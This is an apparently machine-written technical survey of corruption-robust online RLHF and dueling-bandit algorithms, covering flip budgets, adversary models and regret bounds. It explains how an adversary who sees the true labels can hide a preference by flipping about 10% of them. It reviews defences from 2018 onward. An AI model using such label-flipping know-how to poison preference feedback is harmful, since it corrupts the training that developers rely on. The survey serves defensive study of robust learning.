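# Corruption-Robust Online RLHF: Learning from Preferences under a Bounded Budget of Manipulated Feedback

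## Online preference learning under a manipulation budget

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a numerical score for good behaviour. People choose the better of two outputs from the system. A learning algorithm uses many of these choices to infer a reward, a number for how good each output is. It then adjusts the system's policy, the rule that picks the next word or action, so that its outputs receive higher rewards. Developers use RLHF in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and in robotics and autonomous driving.

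Online RLHF updates the policy after each human comparison, before requesting the next one. Weng, He and Zhou (2026) describe this loop for a language model in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives, the current policy generates one response, another sampling policy generates a second, and a person says which is better. The learner adds this comparison to its data as a binary label before the next round begins.

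When a system acts over many steps, as a robot does, its output is a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. One of the two trajectories being compared may then serve only as a reference. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) compares every new trajectory with the same fixed reference trajectory. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates a new reference trajectory in each episode by running a fixed reference policy.

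Offline RLHF, by contrast, trains on comparisons collected in advance, so the answers don't affect which comparisons are collected. Manipulation there means false entries in a fixed dataset. For instance, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who can corrupt a set fraction of the pairs.

In online learning, a false label can affect later comparisons. It shifts the reward estimate, which shapes the policy, and the policy determines which outputs people compare next. Ni and Lai warn that optimising the policy may reinforce an error that began in the labels. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, mention fake ratings, click fraud and malicious users as possible sources of false labels. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback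 Attack on Online RLHF*, add commercial competitors and individuals with a grudge.

Any guarantee requires a limit on how much feedback an adversary can falsify. An adversary who controls every label could answer as if the reward were a different one, and no algorithm could detect it. Researchers therefore give the adversary a budget and study how much reward the learner loses as the budget grows.

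### From rewards to preferences

People do not pick the better output every time, so the theory needs a rule that turns rewards into probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If outputs a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), then

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

Suppose answer A has reward 1.08 and answer B has reward 0.68. Then A wins with probability 2.94 / (2.94 + 1.97), or about 60% (own calculation).

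Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^r(a) turns it into σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the preference probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. A function that turns a reward difference into a preference probability is called a link function, and σ is the logistic, or sigmoid, function. Most of the theory allows other link functions as long as they increase with the difference and satisfy σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. That condition makes A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating A add up to one, so two equally good answers each have a 50% chance. Adding 10 to every reward would change no preference, so comparisons can reveal the reward only up to an additive constant, as Shi and colleagues point out. This does no harm, because the ranking of outputs stays the same.

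The learner needs some structure in the reward to learn about outputs that nobody has compared yet, and the standard assumption is a linear reward model. A known feature map describes each output by d numbers, where d is the feature dimension, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The vector of weights, θ, is unknown, and its length is at most B, the radius. For example, suppose d = 2, with one feature for accuracy and one for brevity, and the true weights are 1.2 and 0.4. Answer A, with features 0.8 and 0.3, has reward 0.96 + 0.12 = 1.08. Answer B is less accurate but shorter, with features 0.4 and 0.5, and has reward 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68 (own calculation). The learner sees the features and the labels and has to estimate the weights from them.

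How easily it can do so depends on how steep the link function is. On the logistic curve, raising the reward difference from 0 to 1 increases the winning probability from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 4 to 5 increases the probability only from 98.2% to 99.3% (own calculation), and a learner would need a great many labels to detect that change. The worst case is given by κ, the smallest slope of the link function over all reward differences that could occur.

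Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, bound the length of each option's feature vector by 1, so differences range from −2B to 2B. For the logistic function the smallest slope is then

κ = 1 / (2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)).

κ is about 0.105 for B = 1, 0.018 for B = 2, and 0.0025 for B = 3 (own calculation). The slope at zero, where the two options are equally good, is 0.25 for any B. Comparing guarantees across papers requires checking how each one scales its features. Ni and Lai bound the difference of two feature vectors by 1, so reward differences stay between −B and B. B = 2 in their scaling therefore gives the same κ as B = 1 in that of Di and colleagues.

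### Dueling bandits and regret

The simplest model of online preference learning is the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one the person prefers. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner picks one option and sees a numerical reward. Di and colleagues study contextual dueling bandits, where each round begins with some context, such as a prompt, and the best option may depend on it.

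The measure of success is regret, the total reward lost over the run against always choosing the best option or policy. For duels, Di and colleagues charge the learner for both options it puts forward. The regret in a round is

2r(best) − r(first option) − r(second option),

and the total is the sum over all T rounds. If A is the best answer available, a duel between A and B costs 0.40 and a duel of B against itself costs 0.80. A duel of A against itself costs nothing. It also teaches nothing, since the learner would see a coin toss whatever the weights were. So the learner has to spend some reward on finding out which option is best before it can settle on it. For trajectories, the same idea applies with policies in place of options: each episode adds the gap in value between the best policy and the one that the learner ran.

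The most important property of regret is how fast it grows. A learner that never improves loses a constant amount per round, so its regret is proportional to T. If regret instead grows like 10√T, the average loss per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million (own calculation). Good algorithms typically achieve √T growth on unmanipulated feedback.

Even when feedback is manipulated, regret is measured against the true rewards, so a learner that serves people badly does not reduce its regret by matching the falsified labels.

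### The flip budget and the adversary's knowledge

For binary labels, manipulation is naturally counted in flips. In each round the adversary either keeps the true label or reverses it, and the learner sees only the result. The flip budget C is the maximum number of labels the adversary can reverse over the whole run. Ni and Lai state this cap pathwise, so it holds in every possible run and not just on average. They give the learner an upper bound on C in advance.

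When feedback is numerical, researchers can measure corruption by counting the corrupted rounds or by adding up the sizes of the corruptions. Di and colleagues observe that the two measures are equal for preference labels, because every flip has size one.

The damage an adversary can do depends on both its budget and what it knows when it corrupts feedback. A strong adversary sees the pair the learner chose and the true label before deciding whether to flip the label. A weak adversary must fix the corruption before seeing the learner's choice in that round. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) allows the weak adversary to know the learner's policy and the entire past, but not the current choice.

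This difference also changes how the budget is counted. A weak adversary has to plan a corruption for every option the learner might pick, and its budget, which Di and Gu write as C∞, is the sum of the largest planned corruption in each round. If a weak adversary marks one pair of answers for reversal in each of 1,000 rounds and the learner picks that pair in only 100 of them, the adversary uses 1,000 units of C∞ to reverse 100 labels (own calculation). A strong adversary can reverse the same 100 labels with a budget of 100, because it can wait until the learner picks the pair.

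Liu and colleagues, in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024), first showed that this difference in knowledge changes the regret a learner can achieve in linear bandits, the numerical-reward version of the problem. In the bounds that Di and Gu tabulate, each unit of corruption adds regret on the order of √d against a weak adversary and d against a strong one. The two figures are not directly comparable because C∞ is never smaller than C and can be much larger.

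Di and colleagues consider the strong adversary more realistic for preference labels, and this seems right because someone who gives a false answer has normally seen both outputs and knows which one they prefer. The assumption is also cautious, because a guarantee that holds against a strong adversary with C flips also holds against any weaker adversary who reverses at most C labels.

### How far 100 flips go

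Answers A and B from above show the effect of flipping labels (all figures in this example are own calculations). Their rewards differ by 0.4, so A wins about 60% of comparisons, or about 600 out of 1,000. Without corruption, this is overwhelming evidence that A is better, more than six standard deviations away from an even split. If a strong adversary reverses 100 of A's wins, which is 10% of the labels, the record becomes about 500 to 500 and the two answers look equally good.

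The adversary needs so few reversals largely because it knows the true labels. Reversing 100 labels at random would flip about 60 of A's wins and 40 of its losses, leaving A ahead by 580 to 420. Erasing the preference with random reversals takes about 500 of them, five times as many as the adversary needs.

The example also gives a rough estimate of the reward lost per flip. If the learner keeps pairing A with B for those 1,000 rounds, it loses 0.4 each time, or 400 in all, which is 4 units of reward per flip. This ratio hardly depends on the gap between the answers, because a smaller gap can be hidden for more rounds but loses less reward in each. With a gap of only 0.1, the better answer wins 52.5% of the time, so 100 flips can hide the preference across about 4,000 comparisons. Each comparison loses 0.1, and the total is again 400. The figure of 4 is one divided by the slope of the logistic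 function at zero. With a flatter link function, the same difference in reward produces a weaker preference, so each flip can cause a larger loss. This is the intuition for why C and 1/κ appear together in the regret guarantees, and formal lower bounds confirm that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss entirely.

### Four ways to measure manipulation

Yang and colleagues study a learner that compares a trajectory with the reference m times and averages the answers. They define a local count of flips as well as a global one. The per-trajectory cap C_loc limits the flips among the repeated comparisons of one trajectory, so manipulation can move the average answer by at most C_loc/m.

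Shi and colleagues instead study feedback from several sources, such as annotators, domain experts and other AI models, which may differ from the ideal judge without anybody intending harm. Each source has its own probability of preferring one trajectory to the other, and the imperfection budget ω caps the sum, over all episodes, of the distance between that probability and the ideal one.

Weng and colleagues borrow the Huber corruption model from robust statistics. The learner sees an honest label with probability 1 − η and a draw from an arbitrary wrong distribution with probability η, where η must be below one half.

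The table shows all four measures for the example with A and B. For C_loc, the 1,000 comparisons are assumed to consist of 20 trajectories, each repeated 50 times and each better than the reference by 0.4.

| Measure | What it caps | What the adversary knows | Value that hides the 60% preference (own calculation) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip budget C | Reversed labels over the whole run | The chosen pair and the true label | 100 | Di and colleagues; Ni and Lai |
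| Per-trajectory cap C_loc | Reversed labels among the m comparisons of one trajectory | The pair and the true labels, before they reach the learner | 5 out of 50 | Yang and colleagues |
| Imperfection budget ω | Summed deviation of one source's preference probabilities | The pair and the history, but not the outcome of the current draw | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 | Shi and colleagues |
| Corrupted fraction η | Share of labels from a wrong distribution | Nothing about the samples in other rounds | 1/6 | Weng and colleagues |

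Corrupting a fraction η of T labels makes C approximately ηT, and the last row shows why this isn't exact. To lower A's winning rate from 60% to 50%, the wrong distribution has to replace a sixth of the labels, or about 167, with votes against A. About 67 of those would have gone against A anyway, so only 100 labels change, and ηT overestimates C. The product ηT is also an average. The number of replaced labels in this example would typically vary by about 12 from run to run, so a designer who needs a hard cap should leave a margin.

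The opposite conversion fails. A guarantee for Huber corruption at η = 1% does not protect against a strong adversary who can flip 1% of the labels. With T = 10,000 and C = 100, that adversary can use all 100 flips on the 1,000 comparisons between A and B, making 10% of those labels false. Huber corruption at η = 1% cannot be concentrated this way. Weng and colleagues assume an oblivious adversary, whose choice of wrong distribution in a round does not depend on the samples in other rounds, and every label faces the same 1% risk. Over the same 1,000 comparisons, A would lose about 6 of its 600 wins (own calculation).

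The budget ω works similarly. Suppose the ideal judge would prefer A with probability 60%, but a source prefers it with probability 50%. We can model the source as an ideal judge with some votes for A flipped to B. The expected number of flips is 0.1 per comparison, which equals the deviation. A budget of ω therefore corresponds to about ω flips on average for each source, or Mω across M sources. As before, these are averages, so the actual number of flips can be higher.

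Timing complicates the conversion from C, the number of flipped labels, to ω, the summed deviation in probability, because the deviation is measured before the label is drawn, while a strong adversary acts afterwards. Suppose the adversary has one flip and waits to reverse A's first win. In each round of waiting, the learner's chance of seeing a win for A drops from 60% to zero, a deviation of 0.6. In about one run in six, the wait lasts at least three rounds, so the summed deviation is at least 1.8 although only one label changes (own calculation). The two measures are equal on average, but a fixed ω of about 1 does not cover every run.

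A learner that knows C_loc can also bound the total number of flips. If it queries N trajectories, the total is at most N times C_loc, or 20 × 5 = 100 in the example. However, a bound on the total barely limits the flips on any one trajectory, since an adversary with 100 flips could reverse all 50 comparisons of one trajectory and still have 50 flips left.

For these reasons, a guarantee against a strong adversary with flip budget C applies more widely than the others in the table. With a suitable margin, it covers the other kinds of manipulation, provided the rest of the setting is the same. But the guarantee can be weak. If 1% of labels are false for as long as the system runs, C grows in proportion to T, and a regret term proportional to C becomes a constant loss per round that more data does not remove.

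### What a defence should achieve

A good defence should have near-optimal regret when C is zero and regret that rises only slowly as C grows. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) met both standards for numerical rewards, up to logarithmic factors. Di and colleagues later did the same for duels, with regret of order (d√T + dC)/κ.

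How a defence should perform on clean feedback (C = 0) depends on whether the designer knows the feedback is clean. If the designer knows that nobody will manipulate the labels, the defence can be switched off. For the offline setting, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, explicitly require their method to reduce to the standard one when the cap on flipped labels is zero. More often, the designer sets a positive cap as a precaution and the attack never comes. One of their defences then still discards as many comparisons as the cap allows, all of them clean, which they acknowledge can bias the result. Online algorithms face the same tension between caution and efficiency, most sharply when the true budget is unknown.

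Slow degradation means that flipped labels add to the ordinary regret of learning rather than multiplying it. Suppose there are T = 10,000 rounds and C = 100 flipped labels, and ignore d, κ and other constants. Regret that grows like √T + C is then 200, while regret that grows like C√T is 10,000, or one full unit of reward per round, which is no better than not learning (own calculation). With honest labels, regret would be 100, so in the additive case reversing 1% of the labels doubles it.

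## The first robust algorithms, from 2018

The first work on the problem dealt with numerical rewards, and its main issue was already whether corruption multiplies the regret or adds to it. It studied the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner chooses among K options. Each option has a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, which the learner doesn't know and observes only with noise. An option's gap Δ is the best average reward minus its own, so each round spent on it adds Δ to the regret.

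Active arm elimination, a standard algorithm for this problem, tries the options in turn and keeps a confidence interval around the average reward of each. After n tries of an option, its interval extends about √(log T / n) to either side of the average. Once an option's interval lies entirely below another's, the algorithm drops that option permanently. It tries an option with gap Δ about log(T)/Δ² times before dropping it, which adds about log(T)/Δ to the regret. With T = 1,000,000 and a gap of 0.2, that is about 345 tries and 69 units of regret (own calculation, ignoring constants).

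The algorithm learns this quickly because it bases nearly all its decisions on a few hundred early observations, which also makes it fragile. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that corrupting a number of early rewards proportional to log T can make the algorithm eliminate the best option. It never tries that option again, so later uncorrupted feedback can't correct the mistake. In the example, it would lose at least 0.2 in every remaining round, or nearly 200,000 in total.

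Algorithms designed for fully adversarial rewards, such as Exp3, do not fail in this way, but their regret grows like √T even when almost all the feedback is honest. Lykouris and colleagues wanted regret that is logarithmic when the feedback is honest and increases gradually with the amount of corruption.

### Parallel layers

Their adversary sees the true rewards of all options in the current round and the probability that the learner will choose each one. It must set the corrupted rewards before the learner draws an option. This makes it a weak adversary, so the relevant budget is C∞, which counts planned corruption.

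A learner that knows C∞ can avoid discarding the best option by widening each confidence interval by C∞/n, the most the adversary can shift an average of n rewards. The extra exploration adds about C∞ to the regret for each inferior option, even if nobody manipulates any rewards.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling. Suppose the learner runs two copies of the elimination algorithm, a fast one and a slow one, and uses the slow copy with probability 1/C∞ in each round. The adversary commits to its corruption before the random draw, so on average only one unit of corruption reaches the slow copy. The slow copy's conclusions are therefore almost as reliable as on clean data, and whenever it eliminates an option, the fast copy eliminates it too.

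For an unknown budget, they run about log T copies of the algorithm, called layers, and pick layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). If C∞ = 100, layer 7 runs in one round out of 128 and receives about 0.8 units of corruption on average (own calculation). The learner doesn't need to know which layer is the right one, because each layer's eliminations also apply to all faster layers. A slower layer can therefore correct the faster layers' choices once it has enough data.

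The disadvantage is the wait. Layer 7 needs about as many tries as the ordinary algorithm to eliminate a bad option, but it runs 128 times less often. In the meantime the faster layers may play that option in every round. The average regret is at most of order

Σ (K·C∞ + log T)/Δ × log(KT),

where the sum runs over the inferior options. The budget C∞ multiplies the 1/Δ terms, and so does the number of options, because the slow layer divides its rounds among up to K options while the fast layers may be playing only one bad one.

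Sampling works only if the adversary can't tell which layer is running. A strong adversary often could, because if the algorithm makes a choice that the fast layers have already ruled out, a slower layer must be running.

### From multiplied to added cost

A year later, *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced the layers with a single algorithm that never eliminates an arm. The algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), is designed for the same weak adversary and does not require C∞ as an input.

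BARBAR works in epochs whose minimum length grows fourfold each time. At the end of an epoch, it estimates the gap of every option from that epoch's rewards alone. In the next epoch, it draws options at random so that an option with estimated gap Δ̂ gets about λ/Δ̂² tries, where λ is a logarithmic factor. An option with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 4λ tries and one with 0.1 gets 100λ. Every option gets at least λ tries per epoch, so the algorithm can correct its estimate of a good option that looked bad because of corruption.

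To see why corruption now adds to the regret, suppose the adversary spends c units in an epoch of N rounds. The learner's draws are random and the adversary cannot foresee them, so the corruption shifts the average reward of any option by at most about 2c/N. This can hide a gap of order c/N but not a much larger one. In the next epoch, the learner tries a wrongly favoured option at most about 4N times, and each try loses on the order of c/N. The total loss is of order c per option, or K·c for all of them. Because BARBAR discards old rewards, the influence of this corruption on its estimates then shrinks by a factor of eight with each further epoch. Adding up the epochs gives regret of order

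K·C∞ + Σ log²(KT)/Δ.

The table compares the two guarantees for a million rounds and ten options, nine of which have a gap of 0.2 from the best option. The figures were calculated for this report with all constants set to one. A learner that never improves loses at most 200,000.

| Corruption C∞ | Multiplied (Lykouris and colleagues) | Added (Gupta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 11,700 |
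| 10 | 83,000 | 11,800 |
| 100 | 735,000 | 12,700 |
| 1,000 | 7,300,000 | 21,700 |

On clean feedback, the two bounds are about equal. The multiplied bound exceeds 200,000, and so becomes useless, at about 26 units of corruption. The added bound stays below 200,000 until about 18,800 units, nearly 2% of all rounds.

Setting the constants to one understates the regret of both algorithms. In BARBAR, the factor λ is 1,024 times a logarithm, or about 12,300 here for a guarantee that holds with 99% probability. The first epoch alone therefore takes about 123,000 rounds of uniformly random choice and incurs a regret of about 22,000 (own calculation). Their benefit is in how regret grows with corruption, and a designer with a short run would need smaller constants than the proof provides.

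The improvement is also clear when the gaps are about √(K/T), the size at which they are hardest to detect. Gupta and colleagues show that their algorithm then tolerates about √(T/K) units of corruption with essentially the same regret as on clean data. For ten options and a million rounds, that is about 316 units (own calculation).

Some loss proportional to the budget is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of two options with a gap of 1 that the adversary makes indistinguishable for the first C∞ rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C∞/2 on average. Gupta and colleagues construct a case in which BARBAR loses on the order of K·C∞, but they leave open whether another algorithm could avoid the factor K without knowing the budget.

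### Duels among a fixed set of options

With comparisons, the options need not have rewards. Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, assume only that each option has a fixed probability of beating each other option, and that one option, the Condorcet winner, beats every other more than half the time. The rest may form a cycle, in which B tends to beat D, D tends to beat E and E tends to beat B. An option's gap is now the Condorcet winner's probability of beating it minus one half, so an option that loses to the winner 60% of the time has a gap of 0.1. Regret in a round is the sum of the gaps of the two options compared.

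Cycles make learning from duels harder than learning from rewards, because a duel between two bad options may give the learner no information about which option is the winner. With rewards, a learner that tries a bad option at least finds out how good that option is.

Winner Isolation With Recourse (WIWR), an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues, always keeps a provisional winner, the anchor, in the duel. It draws a challenger at random, favouring options with small estimated gaps, as BARBAR does. If the challenger has won most of its recorded duels against the anchor, it becomes the new anchor. WIWR estimates the gaps from the most recent epoch only and never removes an option from the draw.

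While the wrong option is the anchor, even honest labels distort the gap estimates, because each challenger is compared with the wrong opponent. Agarwal and colleagues treat these rounds as a further form of corruption and bound their number. Corruption can cause the true winner to lose the anchor position, or fail to regain it, on the order of C_win/Δ_min times. Δ_min is the smallest gap, and C_win counts only the reversals that the adversary plans among the winner's K − 1 possible duels, summed over all rounds. After each such event, the algorithm takes about K rounds to draw the true winner again, and each of those rounds can distort the estimates of K options. This gives a corruption term of order K²·C_win/Δ_min.

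WIWR doesn't need the budget as an input. Its adversary is again weak, because it sees the outcomes of all possible duels in a round but must reverse some of them before the learner picks a pair.

The guarantee is loose. With ten options, gaps of 0.1 and C_win = 100, the corruption term is 100,000 before constants. Another term, which depends on neither T nor the corruption, adds about 414,000 (own calculation). Playing two inferior options in each of a million rounds would lose only 200,000, so the bound is uninformative for a run of that length. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must lose an amount proportional to the budget, but their guarantee is far above this minimum. They ask whether the factor 1/Δ_min is inevitable.

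### Two learners playing each other

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) reduces the dueling problem to two ordinary bandit problems. One learner picks the left option and another picks the right. The learner whose option loses the comparison receives a loss of 1, and the other receives 0.

The reduction works because these two losses always add up to 1. Suppose the left learner plays an option with gap 0.1 and the right learner plays one with gap 0.2. Had the left learner played the winner instead, it would have lost to the right learner's option with probability 0.3, and the right learner, had it played the winner, would have lost to the left learner's option with probability 0.4. These expected losses add up to 0.7 instead of 1, so the learners' combined regret is 0.3, the sum of the two gaps (own calculation). Saha and Gaillard count half of this sum as the regret of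 the duel, which makes it the average of the two learners' regrets, so any guarantee for the single learners carries over to the duel.

Each learner faces an opponent whose choices change as it learns, so an algorithm that assumes fixed average rewards would not be reliable. Saha and Gaillard use an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin (2021) that, without advance knowledge of how the rewards behave, has logarithmic regret when they are well behaved and regret of order √(KT) when they are arbitrary. This is called a best-of-both-worlds guarantee. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) seeks the same kind of guarantee for rounds that compare several options at once.

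The resulting algorithm, Versatile-DB, has an average regret of at most about

Σ (4 log T + 12)/Δ + 2·C_win,

plus a few small terms. One C_win enters because the learners respond to corrupted labels, and the other because regret counts the true preferences. In the example with ten options and gaps of 0.1, the full bound is about 6,130 on clean labels and 6,330 with C_win = 100 (own calculation). These figures include all the constants.

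Versatile-DB does not require the budget as an input. The model assigns a possibly reversed outcome to every duel, played or not, and the analysis assumes the corrupted preferences are fixed before the learners draw their options. The guarantee therefore covers only a weak adversary. It also bounds only expected regret, whereas the bound for WIWR holds with high probability.

Saha and Gaillard tested the algorithm on ten options with 20% and 40% of labels flipped at random, averaging over 20 runs. It had the lowest regret of the five algorithms they compared, which did not include WIWR. These tests are weak evidence of how the algorithm handles manipulation, because random flips slow learning without steering it toward a wrong option. Flipping 40% of labels shrinks every gap to a fifth of its size but keeps the options in the same order (own calculation).

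### An adversary who sees the pair

All the algorithms so far depend on the adversary committing before the learner chooses. *Dueling Bandit* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Attack-Aware RUCB (AA-RUCB), which is meant for a strong adversary. It requires the designer to supply the flip budget C.

AA-RUCB modifies an older algorithm, Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), which keeps an optimistic estimate of how often each option beats each other one. An option remains a candidate as long as its optimistic winning rate against every rival is at least one half. In each round, RUCB picks a candidate and pairs it with the rival that has the highest optimistic winning rate against it. For a pair with N comparisons so far, AA-RUCB sets the optimistic rate at round t to

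observed rate + √(α log t / N) + α·C·√(log t) / (N·K²),

where α is a tuning parameter above one half. The last term is new and is there to absorb the flips. Without corruption the designer can set C to zero, which gives back the original algorithm. Lyu and colleagues state a regret of order K² log T + C√(log T), where regret counts how often the learner plays an option other than the winner, whatever its gap.

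The new term, however, is too small at first. An adversary who uses all C flips on one pair can shift its observed winning rate by C/N. The margin is that large only when α√(log t) is at least K², which means after exp(K⁴/α²) rounds. In the proof, these rounds form an initial phase in which the guarantee does not apply, and their regret enters the bound as a constant. With only two options and α = 0.6, this phase lasts about 2 × 10^19 rounds. Lyu and colleagues simulated ten options with α = 0.6 for 500,000 rounds. By the end, the margin covers about 2% of the shift that a concentrated attack could cause (own calculations).

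Regret in those simulations grew more slowly than the number of rounds. But a simulation tests a defence against one particular attack, and a proof is needed to cover the others. Choosing α near K² would make the margin large enough from the start, but it would also multiply the exploration needed for each pair by roughly K² (own calculation), so the stated rate would no longer hold.

The table summarises the five algorithms, leaving out constants and, except in the last row, logarithms.

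| Algorithm | Feedback | Must know the budget | Adversary sees the choice | Regret due to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | Rewards | No | No | K·C∞·Σ 1/Δ |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | Rewards | No | No | K·C∞ |
| WIWR (Agarwal and colleagues) | Duels | No | No | K²·C_win/Δ_min |
| Versatile-DB (Saha and Gaillard) | Duels | No | No | C_win |
| AA-RUCB (Lyu and colleagues) | Duels | Yes | Yes | C√(log T), after the initial phase |

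The budgets in the last column measure corruption differently. If an adversary plans to reverse all nine of the winner's duels in each of 100 rounds, C∞ is 100 and C_win is 900, but at most 100 labels actually change.

### Why the number of options matters

These guarantees are useful for a search engine choosing among ten ranking methods, but not for a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has about 10^47 possible responses of just ten pieces (own calculation). All five algorithms learn about each option separately, so they would have to try every response at least once, and a regret guarantee that grows with K would exceed any realistic number of rounds.

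Limiting the choice to a few candidate responses per prompt does not solve the problem, because each new prompt brings new candidates. Knowing which response won on the last prompt does not help to choose among them unless something connects the old responses to the new ones.

The linear reward model provides that connection, because every comparison gives information about the same d weights. In the guarantee of Di and colleagues, the feature dimension d replaces K. The model makes stronger assumptions, however. It puts all responses in a single order, which rules out the preference cycles that WIWR and Versatile-DB allow, and it requires features that capture what people value.

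### Reward-based algorithms in 2026

For numerical rewards, the theory of linear models is now nearly complete. When the model's weights are fixed, He and colleagues (2022) achieved regret of order d√T + dC against a strong adversary by making the learner rely less on observations it is uncertain about. This regret matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

Recent work relaxes the remaining assumptions. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) allows noise with such extreme outliers that its variance may be infinite. The paper's algorithm uses the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small prediction errors but only linearly for large ones, limiting the influence of any single extreme reward. The algorithm reduces this influence further when the corruption budget is large or the learner has little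 information about the chosen option.

An earlier method for corruption combined with outliers reprocessed all past data in every round. Tani and Futami's method needs only a fixed amount of computation per round and also has a guarantee for an unknown corruption budget. With finite variance, the rate for a known budget is again d√T + dC. With heavier tails, each unit of corruption does more damage. If only moments up to order 1.5 are finite, the damage grows by a factor of T^(1/6), which is 10 over a million rounds (own calculation). Binary labels have no outliers of this kind, so the result matters mainly for numerical feedback.

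The problem is harder when an adversary also changes the true weights from round to round. Di and Gu settled the achievable regret for this case in October 2026. Corruption differs from a change in the weights because a strong adversary can make it depend on the option the learner drew, and because regret is still measured on the clean rewards.

Rarely chosen options give such an adversary leverage because of how these algorithms estimate rewards. The learner sees a reward only for the option it draws, and it divides that reward by the probability of drawing that option so that its estimates are correct on average. If the probability is 1%, the observed reward is multiplied by 100.

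A weak adversary has to commit about 100 units of corruption, on average, to corrupt one such draw, so each unit shifts the summed estimate by only about 1. A strong adversary can wait for the draw and shift the estimate by 100 with a single unit (own calculation). Versatile-DB divides by probabilities in the same way, so its guarantee does not automatically extend to an adversary who sees the chosen pair.

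Di and Gu's algorithm, CRW-FTRL, is a follow-the-regularised-leader method. In each round, such methods choose probabilities that favour the options with the highest estimated rewards so far, while a penalty term, the regulariser, keeps the probabilities from concentrating too soon. CRW-FTRL gives each option a radius, a number that never decreases and that controls how strongly corruption can move the option's estimate. The radius replaces the inverse probability, so the adversary gains less by waiting for a rare draw. The regulariser also depends on the radii and contains a term that cancels the remaining error.

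For K options, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC with high probability, provided the learner knows C. For general sets of options, it is of order d√T + dC. The best earlier bound, by Liu and colleagues, was √(d³T) + dC. With d = 100 and a million rounds, the first term falls from 1,000,000, which is no guarantee, to 100,000 (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms).

The bound now depends on the number of options only through its logarithm, which is about 108 for 10^47 options. The computation still scales with the number itself, because CRW-FTRL maintains a probability for every option. To cover a general set, it needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with d. Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the same rate.

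## Weighting comparisons by uncertainty, 2024

In 2024, Di and colleagues extended He and colleagues' weighting method from numerical rewards to comparisons. Their algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandit (RCDB), has regret of order d√T/κ + dC/κ against a strong adversary, provided the learner is given the flip budget C.

RCDB limits how far any single label can move its estimate, without trying to identify which labels are false. The limit is strictest for pairs about which the algorithm has little information.

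### The problem that weights solve

Both algorithms build on optimism, a principle best known from OFUL, an algorithm for linear rewards that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published in 2011. After each round, OFUL estimates a parameter vector from the rewards seen so far and forms a confidence set of all vectors within a certain distance of the estimate, called the confidence radius. It then picks the option that would have the highest reward under the most favourable vector in the set. Either the option turns out to be good, or its observed reward provides evidence that it isn't and the set shrinks.

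With uncorrupted rewards, a radius of order √d keeps the true vector inside the set, and the regret is of order d√T. Corrupted rewards shift the estimate, so the true vector may fall outside the set. The simplest remedy is a larger radius, but this makes the learner explore more in every round. As He and colleagues explain, earlier methods increased the radius in proportion to the corruption budget C because they assumed that each corrupted reward did as much damage as any reward could. Zhao, Zhou and Gu (2021) took this approach in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, and their regret contains a term of order dC√T, which is C times the regret without corruption.

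Bogunovic and colleagues (2021) used repetition to avoid the multiplication. Their algorithm tries a carefully chosen batch of options about C² times in all, so that it estimates every direction well and no single reward has much influence. This requires the same finite set of options in every round, so the method can't be used for chatbots.

Jiafan He and colleagues achieved the same limit on influence without repeating anything. They fitted the parameter by weighted least squares, giving a low weight to any reward from an option the learner was still uncertain about. Bandit algorithms already commonly used weighted regression to discount noisy rewards, or old rewards in a changing environment, but not to limit corruption in this way.

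### What comparisons change

Labels carry less information than rewards. A numerical reward is the true value plus noise, so the learner can compute the least-squares estimate from running totals with an explicit formula. A label depends on the reward difference only through the link function, so the learner has to solve an equation for its estimate in every round, and the guarantee depends on the slope κ.

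The second change is to the rule for choosing which options to compare. Di and colleagues point out that a duel differs from an ordinary bandit round because the learner sees a label about the difference between two rewards but is judged on their sum. If the learner treated a duel between options a and b as one imaginary option, with the features of a minus those of b, and maximised that option's reward, it would always pair the best option with the worst. RCDB therefore takes its rule for choosing pairs from MaxPairUCB, a dueling algorithm without protection against flips that Di had published with other colleagues in 2023.

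### One round of RCDB

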